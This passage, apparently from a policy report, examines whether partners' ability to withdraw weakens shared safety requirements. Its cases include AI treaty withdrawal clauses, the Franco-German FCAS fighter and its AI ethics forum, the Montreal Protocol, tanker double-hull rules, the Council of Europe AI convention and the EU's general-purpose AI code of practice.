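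The earlier periods come from Finke's survey. He compares his own four months with the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (2010), most of which gave the remaining members longer to prepare.

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, that some weaker states stay out, and that the members cannot physically stop anyone's AI development. An outside state might then obtain enough chips to match the leading members. If the members had to wait a year before responding, that state might overtake them. A four-month wait matches the fastest construction so far, though the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months. Members that could monitor the world's chips and detect a rival early would have less need to withdraw quickly. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause at all.

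*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025, starts from the fear that a departing member would set off a race. It proposes twelve months' notice and certification that the state will be unable to do dangerous AI work after it leaves.

The draft also lets members take "protective actions" against any state trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it has signed. They would normally begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort they could use cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy hardware by military force. Leaving would therefore not free a state to race. If the threat of force is believable, leaving is worth very little to any state, and under the outside-option principle a threat to leave should not loosen the rules.

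The two proposals differ mainly on whether a coalition can stop outsiders. There is little reason to let a member leave quickly if it can, but otherwise a long notice period keeps careful members bound while others catch up. A long notice period also keeps the old limit in force during a dispute, which helps the strict side. But Finke warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that gives them too little freedom, and the Institute's drafters concede that the political will for their version does not yet exist.

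The five-year term in Finke's plan may matter more for erosion than the notice period. By the end of the term, the members should have settled when to relax the limit. If they haven't, they may extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A lax member could then refuse an extension unless the strict members accepted a looser limit, without having to withdraw or cite extraordinary events. If the strict members refused, the old limit would expire with the agreement.

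The 86 agreements in the treaty record show what states were willing to sign, which helps in judging whether a proposal is realistic, but they are not enough to determine how long the notice should be. Testing whether longer notice keeps rules strict would require comparing how the rules changed under short and long notice periods.

### Conflict and delay in internet standards

Companies can leave a technical committee far more easily than a state can leave a treaty, and the committee usually can't force anyone to adopt its standards. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose volunteers write many of the rules that computers follow to communicate online. The task force decides by consensus, so a determined minority can hold up a proposal.

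Between 1993 and 2003, the organisation became much slower at producing standards. Over the same period the internet grew from a research network into a large business, and companies had more to gain from a standard that suited their own products. Simcoe measured commercial involvement partly through the addresses of people writing to each working group's mailing list. He also compared proposed standards with documents that the organisation publishes only for information, which companies have less reason to fight over. If the organisation had only become less efficient overall, both kinds of document should have slowed down equally. He found that conflict over who would benefit could explain the slowdown in standards.

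This supports part of Fearon's argument that parties hold out longer when more depends on the result, but it doesn't show that the standards became weaker. A delay can protect a strict requirement from a looser replacement, but for AI it could also keep an outdated test in use. Delays matter for the European Union's AI rules because those rules rely partly on technical standards.

Simcoe's case also differs from a safety agreement in what the members want. Most companies benefit when everybody uses the same internet protocol, even if they disagree about which one. A company that would prefer no release limit has less reason to keep negotiating.

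### Choosing a friendly standards body

A company that dislikes one committee's demands can often take its technology to another. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, explain that companies will not necessarily all choose the most lenient one, because they also want users to trust the approval.

In a simplified version, users can see part of a technology's value, but its hidden quality could be anything from −10 to 10, with every value equally likely. A standards body approves the technology if its hidden quality exceeds some cutoff. With a cutoff of −6, the average hidden quality of approved technologies is 2, and with a cutoff of 6 it is 8. Users adopt an approved technology if its visible value plus this average is at least zero.

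A company whose technology has a visible value of −2 can therefore go to the lenient body, which approves 80% of candidates. A company with a visible value of −8 needs the strict body, which approves only 20%. The second company could also offer users a concession, such as a cheaper licence. If the concession were worth 4 to users, a body with a cutoff of −2 would be strict enough, and the company's chance of approval would rise to 60%.

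Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2007) tested these ideas in *The Rules of Standard-Setting Organizations*, using data on several dozen standards bodies. Bodies that were friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them, as the model predicts, though this link was weaker where companies had only a few bodies to choose from. The friendlier bodies also tended to attract better technologies. A lenient body's excellent record therefore does not prove that leniency is safe, because owners of the strongest technologies may have chosen that body.

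These are correlations across organisations at one time, so they show how companies and standards bodies sort themselves, not how one body's rules change after a member threatens to leave. The mechanism also depends on users refusing badly tested products. Hospitals might well avoid a medical model that gave wrong diagnoses. They would have less reason to avoid one that was excellent at diagnosis but also helped strangers misuse pathogens, since most of the harm would fall on people who never chose the product. For that kind of requirement, competition between standards bodies could still reward leniency.

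### More partners and slower projects

The number of partners in a joint arms project is easier to measure than their options for leaving. Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, found no evidence that additional partner nations lengthened development times in defence and aerospace, although many people in the field believe that more partners mean more conflict and longer delays. A comparison of Airbus, a European collaboration, with Boeing gave a similar result. The study's sample was small and its data were poor, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

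The number of partners may matter less than whether they stay. Kanniainen and Lehtonen (2018) describe a plan by ten European countries to buy tanker aircraft together in *Joint Procurements in Building National Defence*, an earlier version of their work on joint purchasing. Most of the original countries pulled out, and Germany later considered coming back. Norway left an artillery project with Sweden, and the two countries' joint purchase of military trucks then ran into delays. Neither example shows whether the remaining partners lowered their technical requirements to keep the project going. If they had, the equipment might have arrived sooner, making the project look more efficient in data on development times.

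## Case histories of fighter aircraft, space missions and environmental treaties

To see how a requirement changed, one has to follow a single project from its first agreement to its end, because counts of departures and partner nations don't show this. The largest recent example is a European fighter aircraft. Most of its requirements concerned the aircraft's capabilities, but the programme also had a group working on the responsible use of AI.

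### The Future Combat Air System

French President Emmanuel Macron and German Chancellor Angela Merkel launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. Its central element was a crewed fighter that would fly with drones and share data with them through a secure network, the "combat cloud". In June 2026, Macron and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz abandoned the fighter after months of deadlock. Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, values the project at €100 billion.

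The partners never agreed on what the fighter was for. France wanted an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Merz said that Germany didn't need one. Archambault (2026) reports in *The Restructuring of FCAS* the French view that these requirements had been known since 2017 and belonged to France's own version of the aircraft, not to the shared programme. But the shared design had to allow for them. An aircraft that lands on a carrier needs a stronger frame and landing gear, and the ship's catapult limits how heavy it can be, so the requirement would probably have affected the German and Spanish versions too.

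Germany and Spain wanted strong air-to-air combat, and better stealth and electronic warfare than their Eurofighters offer. Stealth was not necessarily a priority for France, so Germany and Spain were the strict partners on that requirement, while France was the strict partner on carrier landings. In September 2025, eight years after the launch, Éric Trappier, the head of the French manufacturer Dassault, told a parliamentary commission that the partners had still not agreed on the size of the aircraft.

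The companies also argued about who was in charge. Dassault led the work on the fighter, but the governments had agreed to split that work into equal thirds, and Airbus held both the German and the Spanish share. Trappier wanted to divide the work and choose the subcontractors himself. Dassault denies reports that in 2025 it demanded 80% of the work. According to 24 Chasa's *Франция и Германия се отказват от съвместния си проект за изтребител*, Dassault wanted to lead to protect its intellectual property, while Airbus wanted a more equal partnership with substantial technology transfer. Tucker's model of partners who are also rivals describes the same conflict, in which a strong firm fears that its partner will catch up.

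All three countries could leave, but not on equal terms. Dassault has long experience building fighters alone, and Trappier said he was willing to do so again. UNIAN's *Франція та Німеччина не змогли домовитися про створення власного винищувача FCAS*, which relays several European outlets, notes that France has the engineers but may lack the money, and mentions India as a possible partner. Germany is considering a partnership with Sweden or the fighter that Britain, Italy and Japan are developing. Spain may be in the hardest position, because it will eventually need aircraft for its carrier and has decided against the American F-35B. Leaving also put nine years of joint work at risk. Archambault considers it nearly impossible to have a new system in service by 2040, when France needs one for its nuclear deterrent.

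Neither side persuaded the other to drop its main requirements. In 2022, the governments forced a compromise on working practices so that the project could enter its next phase, but the underlying dispute continued. By February 2026, industry was promoting a "two-aircraft solution", in which Airbus and Dassault would each build a fighter and share only the combat cloud, according to Up in the Sky's *Europese straaljager lijkt uiteen te vallen* (2026). This is the break-up among the three outcomes in Slapin's game, and the partners had hardly any shared requirement that could erode.

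The break-up fits the bargaining models, which predict one when each side prefers its alternative to any compromise the other would accept. Archambault instead blames the governments, which did not decide early on what the aircraft should do and left the question to companies with good reasons to disagree.

The engine is a useful comparison because the same governments were involved and could leave just as easily. The French company Safran and the German company MTU Aero founded a joint venture, with Safran taking the rear of the engine and MTU Aero the front, and worked together with far less conflict. A government's ability to leave therefore doesn't by itself explain what happened to the fighter, though it could still have contributed. The new engine had to be much more powerful than those in the Rafale and the Eurofighter, and Archambault thinks this is one reason the companies accepted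 a fixed division of the work. They may have needed each other more than Dassault needed Airbus.

Work on the engine stalled anyway, because the programme required all its parts to move from one phase to the next together so that they would fit each other. When work on the fighter stopped, the engine, the sensors and the combat cloud could not enter the next phase, and their contracts began to run out. A break-up over one requirement can therefore stop other parts of a project on which the partners mostly agree.

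### France's first departure, in 1985

France had left a joint European fighter project once before. In the early 1980s it wanted a fairly light aircraft that could also fly from carriers, while Britain, Germany and Italy wanted a heavier one built mainly for air combat. France also wanted to lead the project. It was able to leave because Dassault could build a fighter alone, although France then had to pay for the whole development.

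France left in 1985 and built the Rafale, while Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain built the Eurofighter. Both groups got an aircraft closer to what they had wanted, but two aircraft had to be developed instead of one. As in Slapin's game, the split spared each side a compromise. It also ended any requirements that France shared with the other four.

It is hard to tell whether military needs or industrial interests caused this split. A lighter aircraft suited both the French carriers and the engine that a French company was already developing. The later case is unclear for the same reason, since France again wanted both a carrier aircraft and the leading role.

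The remaining partners were in a better position in 1985, because Britain had the experience to help complete the project without France. Germany and Spain now have no ready European alternative, as UNIAN points out. It is also less clear which side left in 2026. Macron and Merz reached the decision together, but the French were unhappy that Germany announced it unilaterally. The two companies had received no warning, so even Dassault did not control the timing, although its willingness to build alone had made a break-up more believable.

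### The programme's ethics work

FCAS would have used AI to identify targets, plan missions and steer swarms of drones. In 2019, Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, began to assemble the FCAS Forum, a panel of experts on responsible technology. The forum was to "define and propose" ethical and legal guard rails, according to Airbus' *FCAS responsible use of new technologies* (2020). The forum had no power to impose them on the three governments.

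The forum's discussions drew on *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, a white paper by Azzano, Boria and other Airbus engineers. They conclude that the system needs "meaningful human control" at the most important points of its design. A human would either be "in the loop", making the decisions and acting on them, or "on the loop", watching the system and able to intervene. They leave open how this would work in several difficult situations, such as when a drone loses its data link or encounters an unplanned target.

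The engineers also tried out a checklist for trustworthy AI that an expert group had written for the European Commission, with 131 questions in seven categories. They applied the transparency and accountability categories to target identification, one of eight planned uses of AI, and found about 90% of those questions fully applicable. They left human oversight, technical robustness and the other three categories for later. *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (FCAS Forum, 2021) lists completing the checklist and adapting it for military use as next steps.

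Airbus then hired Fraunhofer FKIE and the company DMI Solutions to build a demonstrator. Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence* says the demonstrator was meant to help prepare for the certification and ethical approval of FCAS. Koch (2022), in *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, explains that soldiers would use the demonstrator to experience AI-assisted targeting under stress as realistic as possible.

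One of Koch's principles directly addresses split responsibility by requiring the system's design to guarantee that a particular person is always responsible, however many automated parts it has. He calls this "accountable responsibility" and considers it more fundamental than having a human in or on the loop. He also argues that fully automated weapons on uncrewed aircraft may sometimes be justified or even necessary. This doesn't count as the erosion of a shared requirement, though it could look like a loosening compared with the engineers' paper, because the two texts have different authors and neither was binding.

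The forum also had trouble becoming a shared project. At a meeting in October 2021, the organisers welcomed a Spanish colonel as the first participant from Spain because they wanted a more European discussion, according to FCAS Forum (2021). Yet the panel listed on the home page, FCAS Forum's *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System*, includes nobody from Dassault or from the French or Spanish government. In May 2026, a month before the fighter project ended, the page still featured the record of a meeting from March 2023. Participants at that meeting discussed the state of the demonstrator and how much Russia's attack on Ukraine had changed the strategic situation, according to FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023). If governments lost interest in limits on military AI after that, the war is at least as plausible a reason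 as any partner's option to leave.

Some of the work may outlast the fighter. The European Defence Agency (2025) devotes a section of its own white paper to the engineers' white paper, alongside international AI standards and guidelines. Shephard Media's *FCAS future fighter jet collapse* cites a German government official as saying that the combat cloud will continue as a "European system of systems", and Koch wrote his principles largely with that cloud in mind. Archambault, however, expects any continuation to need new objectives and perhaps new teams. The white paper and the demonstrator remained proposals by Airbus and a mostly German circle of experts. A requirement can fail in this way before the partners ever adopt it, without anyone weakening it.

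### Whether joint arms projects dilute requirements

*Pros and Cons of International Weapons Procurement Collaboration* (Lorell and Lowell, 1995) describes four European aircraft. Only the Alpha Jet clearly turned out less capable than its more ambitious partners had hoped, as most would have if joint projects usually settled on what the least ambitious partner wanted.

| Aircraft | Partners | Whose needs prevailed | Result for the other side |
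|---|---|---|---|
| Transall transport aircraft | France, Germany | France, which wanted a long-range aircraft for North Africa | Germany bought far more capacity than it needed |
| Jaguar | Britain, France | Britain, which wanted an attack aircraft | France, which wanted a cheap trainer, got a more capable and expensive aircraft |
| Alpha Jet | France, Germany | France, which wanted a trainer | Germany got a much more modest attack aircraft than it had expected |
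| Tornado | Britain, Germany, Italy | Britain, which wanted a long-range strike aircraft | Germany had preferred a lighter air-defence fighter |

The more demanding requirements prevailed in the Transall and the Jaguar, and the less demanding ones in the Alpha Jet. The Tornado is harder to classify because the British and German requirements differed in kind rather than in strictness. Lorell and Lowell expect the partner with the least political or technical weight to give way. This resembles the prediction of the bargaining models, but Lorell and Lowell did not measure what each country could have obtained by leaving. The table covers only these four completed aircraft and omits projects that broke up over their requirements, such as the fighter of the early 1980s.

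France stayed in the Jaguar project although its share of the costs grew by 309% between 1965 and 1970. It then started the Alpha Jet with Germany to get the trainer it had originally wanted. A partner that gives way on a requirement may therefore stay in the project and try to meet that requirement elsewhere.

Partners can also add requirements until one aircraft has to fill every role. Moravcsik, in *The European armaments industry at the crossroads*, thinks there may be some truth in the complaint that joint projects produce compromise weapons that suit no single task. But he points out that almost all the tactical aircraft in development at the time had several roles, including those that one country was building alone. Rising costs push every air force towards a single multi-purpose aircraft. He also finds that joint projects' reputation for waste is exaggerated. After adjusting for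 inflation, exchange rates and changed specifications, he puts the Tornado at no more than 10–15% over budget.

In the Jaguar project, the partners partly got around their disagreement by sharing the airframe and engines but installing different electronics. The British version had a laser range finder and a digital navigation system, and the French version had much simpler equipment. The two-aircraft plan for FCAS went further, with only the network in common. Partners in an AI project could do something similar by sharing a base model and each adding their own filters. The strict partner would not have to compromise on its own service, but users of the lax partner's service would have weaker protection.

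Performance requirements may accumulate more readily than safety requirements. An air force that insists on longer range gets an aircraft with longer range, whereas a partner that insists on a stricter pathogen test bears part of the delay while most of the benefit goes to people outside the project. The fighter aircraft cases are therefore better evidence of how governments bargain than of whether a safety limit would become stricter or looser.

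DeVore and Stai (2019), in *When Collaboration Works*, argue that alliances help joint arms projects survive. If military staff or company managers decide that cooperation no longer serves them, a shared threat gives governments a reason to overrule them. Allies also benefit more from compatible equipment and can worry less about losing their supplies. France, Germany and Spain are allies in NATO, and the threat from Russia had grown sharply by 2026, but their joint fighter project still failed. A single case is only limited evidence against a claim about what usually helps, but it suggests that a shared threat cannot save a project when the partners disagree about what they are building.

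### When the larger partner changes the requirement

In 1980, the United States and three European countries agreed to divide the development of air-to-air missiles. The Americans would build a medium-range missile and the Europeans a short-range one, and each side would buy the other's. France soon dropped out. In 1982, as Lorell and Lowell recount, the United States insisted that the European missile fit the existing launch rails on its aircraft. The Europeans offered an adapter, which the Americans rejected as too heavy. Germany left in 1988, and Britain continued largely alone.

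By 1995 the American missile was selling well, but the US Air Force seemed unlikely to buy the European one because its needs had changed and an upgrade of its own Sidewinder missile now suited them better. Moravcsik had already given a general reason why such bargains fail, which is that the larger partner can always back out more easily. Here, the United States made the requirement more demanding for its partners rather than weakening it, so the case illustrates a different problem with unequal exit. The more dependent partners had to meet a new condition without gaining a secure buyer in return. Technical trouble and changing military needs would have strained the agreement even between equal partners.

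### The International Solar Polar Mission

The clearest case of cancellability comes from space research. In 1979, NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) agreed to build one spacecraft each and send them over the Sun's poles, which no spacecraft had flown over before. The most important requirement was that the two spacecraft pass over opposite poles at the same time, so that scientists could compare the two halves of the Sun under the same conditions.

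NASA could leave with little penalty because the agreement made each side's contribution depend on available funds, and Congress sets NASA's funding every year. But ESA had already ordered its spacecraft and could not fly the mission alone, because it relied on NASA for the launch, the nuclear power source and much of the communication with Earth.

In February 1981, NASA cancelled its spacecraft to meet the budget cuts of the new Reagan administration. NASA had not consulted ESA and told it shortly before the public announcement. ESA protested and suggested that NASA buy a second copy of the European spacecraft, which would have been cheaper than a separate design. NASA declined but kept its promise to launch the European spacecraft. Later named Ulysses, it left Earth in 1990 and passed over the Sun's south pole in 1994 and its north pole in 1995.

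The joint requirement had therefore fallen from two simultaneous views to two views about a year apart, and the mission had also lost the instruments planned for the American spacecraft. No new finding had shown that simultaneous views were unnecessary. This nearly fits the definition of erosion, although the requirement concerned science rather than safety. ESA had to choose between a weaker mission and none, the same kind of choice the agency faces in the medical AI project.

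Here, though, the requirement fell as a side effect of NASA's need to save money, not because NASA threatened to leave in order to loosen it. A rich agency with no other options might have made the same cut. Still, cancelling had few consequences for NASA, which probably influenced where it made the savings. A foreign agency has no votes in Congress and could not easily take its spacecraft to another launcher.

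ESA's experience shaped what Europe asked for when the United States invited it to join a space station in 1984. European governments wanted a binding agreement between states, not only between space agencies, and a say in changes that would affect their part of the station. The partners signed an intergovernmental agreement in 1988 and replaced it with a new version in 1998, after Russia had joined.

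These agreements made leaving slower and more visible, but they didn't solve the budget problem. The 1998 text requires a partner to give at least a year's notice before withdrawing. Each partner's financial obligations still depend on its funding procedures and available money, but it must make its best efforts to obtain the funds and must consult the others if it has trouble doing so. Canada accepted a stronger condition because the station could not do without Canada's robotic arm. If Canada withdraws, it must ensure that the United States can keep using the Canadian equipment. A partner that must leave its contribution behind can do much less damage by withdrawing, so threatening to withdraw gives it less bargaining power.

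The United States remained the partner most free to change its mind. In a 1991 redesign, it cut the station's planned permanent crew from eight to four. In June 1993, a proposal to end the station failed in the House of Representatives by a single vote. After Russia became a partner, the project won the next such vote comfortably. The partnership had given the United States a foreign policy reason to keep the station, but the design had also changed, and some members of Congress may have preferred the new one.

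Governments can also make leaving a project more damaging by linking it to others. In the 1980s, the United States and Germany were developing a missile to protect ships. After it missed in 7 of 15 test firings in 1985, a Senate committee voted to stop its funding. Lorell and Lowell report that the German defence minister warned that an American withdrawal would endanger all future joint projects. The missile eventually entered service. The warning may have helped, but so would better test results. Archambault reports that Macron also linked FCAS to a joint tank project. By July 2026 the tank was in danger too. Linking projects does not always prevent a break-up, and more may be lost when one happens.

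### Double hulls for oil tankers

A partner with a good exit option can also raise a shared requirement. In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. It had a single hull, so the rocks tore open its cargo tanks. A double hull has a second wall about two metres inside the first, which can keep the oil in when the outer wall breaks.

The United States had proposed a similar requirement, double bottoms for tankers, at international conferences in 1973 and 1978, and the other governments refused both times. In 1978 they agreed to position ballast tanks to protect some of the cargo. The rules for ships come mainly from the International Maritime Organization, a UN body, and large shipping countries had little interest in more expensive vessels.

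In August 1990, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act without waiting for other countries. The act required double hulls on new tankers calling at American ports and set dates for phasing out the old ones, mostly between 1995 and 2010. The United States did not have to leave the international organisation to do this. Because it was the world's largest oil importer and could refuse entry to any ship that did not comply, it could set its own rule at little cost beyond somewhat higher transport prices. Shipowners could avoid the rule only by giving up the American market.

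Suppose a double hull adds $10 million to the price of a tanker that will sail for 25 years. If access to American ports raises the owner's profit by $600,000 a year, that access is worth $15 million over the ship's life, ignoring interest. The owner will then order a double hull even if the ship mostly sails elsewhere. If access raises profit by only $200,000 a year, or $5 million in total, the owner will order a single hull and avoid the United States. A strict rule therefore spreads only if the country's market is large enough compared with the cost of complying.

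In March 1992, the International Maritime Organization adopted its own double-hull rule for new tankers ordered from July 1993. The rule also accepted other designs that gave equivalent protection. It made the shared requirement stricter, but the United States, the strictest member, did not accept the rule because it considered the alternatives too permissive.

The same thing happened ten years later, with the European Union as the strict partner. The *Erika* broke up off France in 1999 and the *Prestige* off Spain in 2002. European governments worried that old single-hulled tankers, which were losing access to the United States, would end up in European waters. In 2003 the EU decided to ban single-hulled tankers carrying heavy oil from its ports and to retire the others sooner. That December, the International Maritime Organization brought forward its own phase-out dates. The strict rule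 spread partly because one country's adoption of it diverted the danger towards other countries, giving them more reason to demand it too.

The spills are a rival explanation, since they put pressure on every government at the same time. Many tankers were also old by 1990 and needed replacing soon, which made a rule for new ships cheaper to accept. The failures of 1973 and 1978 suggest that an American proposal was not enough without an American law behind it. But those conferences took place before the *Exxon Valdez*, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the law from that of the accident that led to it.

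### The Montreal Protocol

The countries that signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 wanted to protect the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. They mainly targeted CFCs, chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The original protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The members then tightened this requirement twice within five years.

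| Year of decision | Requirement for CFCs in industrialised countries |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Cut by 50% from the 1986 level, in steps, from 1998 |
| 1990 | End by 2000 |
| 1992 | End by 1996 |

A country could withdraw from the Montreal Protocol after four years, with one year's notice. But Article 4 required members to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop exporting to them as well. A country that left would therefore have lost its CFC trade with all the remaining members. Each new member made this loss larger for countries still outside, which increased the pressure on them to join.

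Trade limits alone might have forced poorer countries to choose between joining an expensive treaty and being shut out of trade. The Protocol gave developing countries that used few CFCs ten more years to comply. In 1990, the members also set up a fund to pay the additional costs of changing to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, and the donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund worked without weakening the treaty's final goal, although the later deadlines allowed more CFC use in the meantime.

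The Protocol also changed what happens when one member objects to a stricter rule. For chemicals it already covers, members first try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a large enough majority can bring the deadlines forward. The decision then binds every member without a new ratification, so a reluctant country must either accept it or leave the whole treaty and face its trade limits. In Slapin's terms, this takes the veto away from a lax partner that would lose a lot by leaving, and the models predict a strict rule in that situation.

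The members planned for these decisions by having scientific and technical panels report at least every four years. New evidence supported most of the tightening, which made it a justified revision by the standard used for loosening. In March 1988, a large group of scientists reported that the ozone layer had thinned over the northern hemisphere too, and the evidence that CFCs had caused the hole over Antarctica was by then very strong. A lax member could still have resisted such evidence if it had held a veto.

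Other treaties can't expect the same result just by copying these clauses. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it was developing substitutes to sell instead. Cheaper substitutes reduced the cost of meeting the stricter deadlines and gave some companies a reason to want those deadlines. The richest countries would also have gained a good deal from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, since less skin cancer at home was worth more to them than the cuts cost. All these conditions improved around the time the trade limits and the fund came into force, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

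The tanker rule relied on outsiders' need for access to the strict side's ports, and the Protocol relied on their need to trade chemicals with it. In the medical AI project, patient data could give the agency similar leverage if the cloud company had no other source for them. The agency would then need to keep the right to withdraw the data if a partner loosened the limit, and to store them in a form that it could take elsewhere.

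## Successive drafts of common AI rules

The first binding treaty on AI has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with non-members, so a country loses almost nothing by staying out. The treaty's public drafts show how much negotiators conceded to bring in a reluctant country. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies also went through several public drafts, but companies that refuse to sign it must still obey the underlying law.

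Most of the changes in these drafts came before anyone had agreed to the rules, so they lowered the initial requirements rather than weakening agreed ones. The EU's AI Act is an exception because the EU postponed some of its duties after adopting them.

### Private companies in the Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In 2022 it set up a committee to write a treaty on AI. Eleven non-member states took part, including the United States, Canada and Japan, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Only the 46 members could vote, as Hoxtell explains in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025). The United States therefore had no formal veto, and its main leverage was that it might not sign.

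The hardest question was whether the treaty should cover private companies. Every draft would have covered a public benefits office that used AI to reject claims, for example, but there was a dispute over whether to cover a bank that used the same software to reject loans.

The table starts with the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), followed by the Council's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* and the three options the Council published in December 2023. The last row is the final treaty, which the Swedish legal site lagen.nu reproduces.

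| Text | Coverage of private companies |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | The treaty applies "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors" |
| July 2023 | It applies to any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, with no mention of who runs it |
| December 2023, option A | Much the same as in July |
| December 2023, option B | It applies to public authorities and those acting for them. For other companies, governments take "appropriate steps" |
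| December 2023, option C | It applies to everybody, but governments address the risks from companies "progressively" |
| Final text, 2024 | Governments apply the treaty to public authorities and companies acting for them. They must "address" the risks from other companies and declare how they will do so |

The January draft came from the committee's chair and was only a basis for negotiation, but the later versions show which side gave way.

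EU officials wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and let each government opt out. The United States said from the beginning that it could accept binding duties only for public bodies and companies working on their behalf. It wanted other companies to be covered only if their government opted in. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the US position. CircleID's *The World's First Treaty on AI* (2024), written from a civil society observer's standpoint, also names the United States as the main opponent of covering companies directly, based on leaks and press reports.

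Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in model won. The final text is a little stricter than that label suggests, since a government cannot declare that it will do nothing about companies, though it can promise very little. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records that Norway promised to apply the treaty's main principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures".

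### Why the other governments gave way

Limits in American law may explain the US position better than any wish to weaken the treaty. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and the Biden administration could mostly bind only federal agencies. Its negotiators had no power to make rules for private companies, so they could not easily promise them.

This explains why the United States asked for the concession. The others could have refused and adopted a stricter treaty without the United States, and civil society groups wanted them to put strong obligations first. But many governments, including Germany, France and Spain, thought broad membership mattered more than an ambitious text. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* also describes a need to keep Canada, Japan and the United States on board.

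The EU also gave up little at home by making this concession, because its AI Act already covered private companies and EU officials expected that complying with the Act would satisfy the treaty. In the bargaining models, a strict partner gives up something it values to keep the other side from leaving. Here the strict side mostly gave up protection for people in other countries, so the concession is weak evidence of how the EU would bargain over its own safety.

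Lobbying during the talks seems to have mattered less. Companies such as Microsoft, Meta and IBM took part, but private-sector attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft, even though that draft's scope was still broad. Hoxtell attributes this to companies expecting general principles that national governments would interpret, rather than new duties that applied to them directly. American companies may have been more active in Washington, where they had more influence over their government's position.

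### The national security exemption

In the same treaty, the United States was the strict partner on national security. Its officials wanted the treaty to cover the use of AI for national security because they feared that countries with poor human rights records could otherwise join without accepting limits on some of their most worrying uses of AI.

The European Commission had no mandate to agree to a treaty covering security matters, because EU governments wanted them left out, as they had with the AI Act. The United States eventually accepted an exemption. Under the final text, exempt activities should still respect international law and democratic institutions. Civil society groups had sought this qualification.

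The less demanding position won on both questions, whereas the United States should have won both if the partner with the best exit option always moved a rule towards its own preference. This result fits the law of the least ambitious program, which Hovi and Sprinz describe, better than it fits an explanation based on American power alone. The EU's member states made up more than half of the Council's membership, and the treaty could hardly succeed without them, so they too could insist on a limit.

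A weakness of the comparison is that American officials said they could sign only if the treaty let each country decide how to treat companies, but they do not seem to have set a similar condition on national security. An exit option that a partner doesn't use as a threat may have no effect on the rule.

### Signatures without ratifications

The concession brought in most of the governments that had asked for it, but only as signatories. The United States and Britain signed on 5 September 2024, the first day they could, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. By late October 2026, the treaty had 21 signatories. Five of the eleven non-member states that took part in the talks had signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

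None of them had ratified it. Only the EU had, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament voted 455 to 101 in favour, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest reported in *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU isn't a member, so at least three of the next four must come from states that are.

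Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that signing alone obliges governments to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. But governments can get good publicity from signing while they put off the parliamentary work of ratifying. Ratification would also create a conference of the parties to interpret the treaty and monitor how governments carried it out.

The negotiators gave up a clear duty on companies in return for signatures that have so far created few obligations. They could have made the concession conditional, for instance by letting a government use the weaker clause only if it ratified within two years. It is unclear whether the United States would have signed on those terms. The Biden administration left office four months after signing, and its successor was much more hostile to international rules on AI.

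The treaty lets each government choose how to deal with companies, so the weak rule for reluctant countries did not lower the rule for the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification, and in its declaration the EU promised to apply the treaty's main chapters to private companies through the AI Act. Similarly, in the Jaguar project, Britain and France shared an airframe but installed different electronics.

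### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Companies that offer the most powerful models have extra duties because these models may pose "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The Act describes these duties only in general terms. A code of practice provides the details, and companies can sign it to show how they comply.

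Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice after consulting companies, governments, researchers and civil society groups. They published three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025. In the first draft, they warned that measures might change or be removed. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) adds that even unchanged passages were not permanent.

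After the second draft, a group of companies that make such models sent the drafters their objections. Their confidential *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* has since appeared in the German parliament's lobbying register, so outsiders can compare what the companies asked for with what they got. The table follows three safety measures and mentions a model's weights, the numbers a company would need in order to copy the model.

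| Measure | Second draft | What the companies wanted | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | On the list of systemic risks that every provider must assess | Take it off the list | Not on the list, but providers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks |
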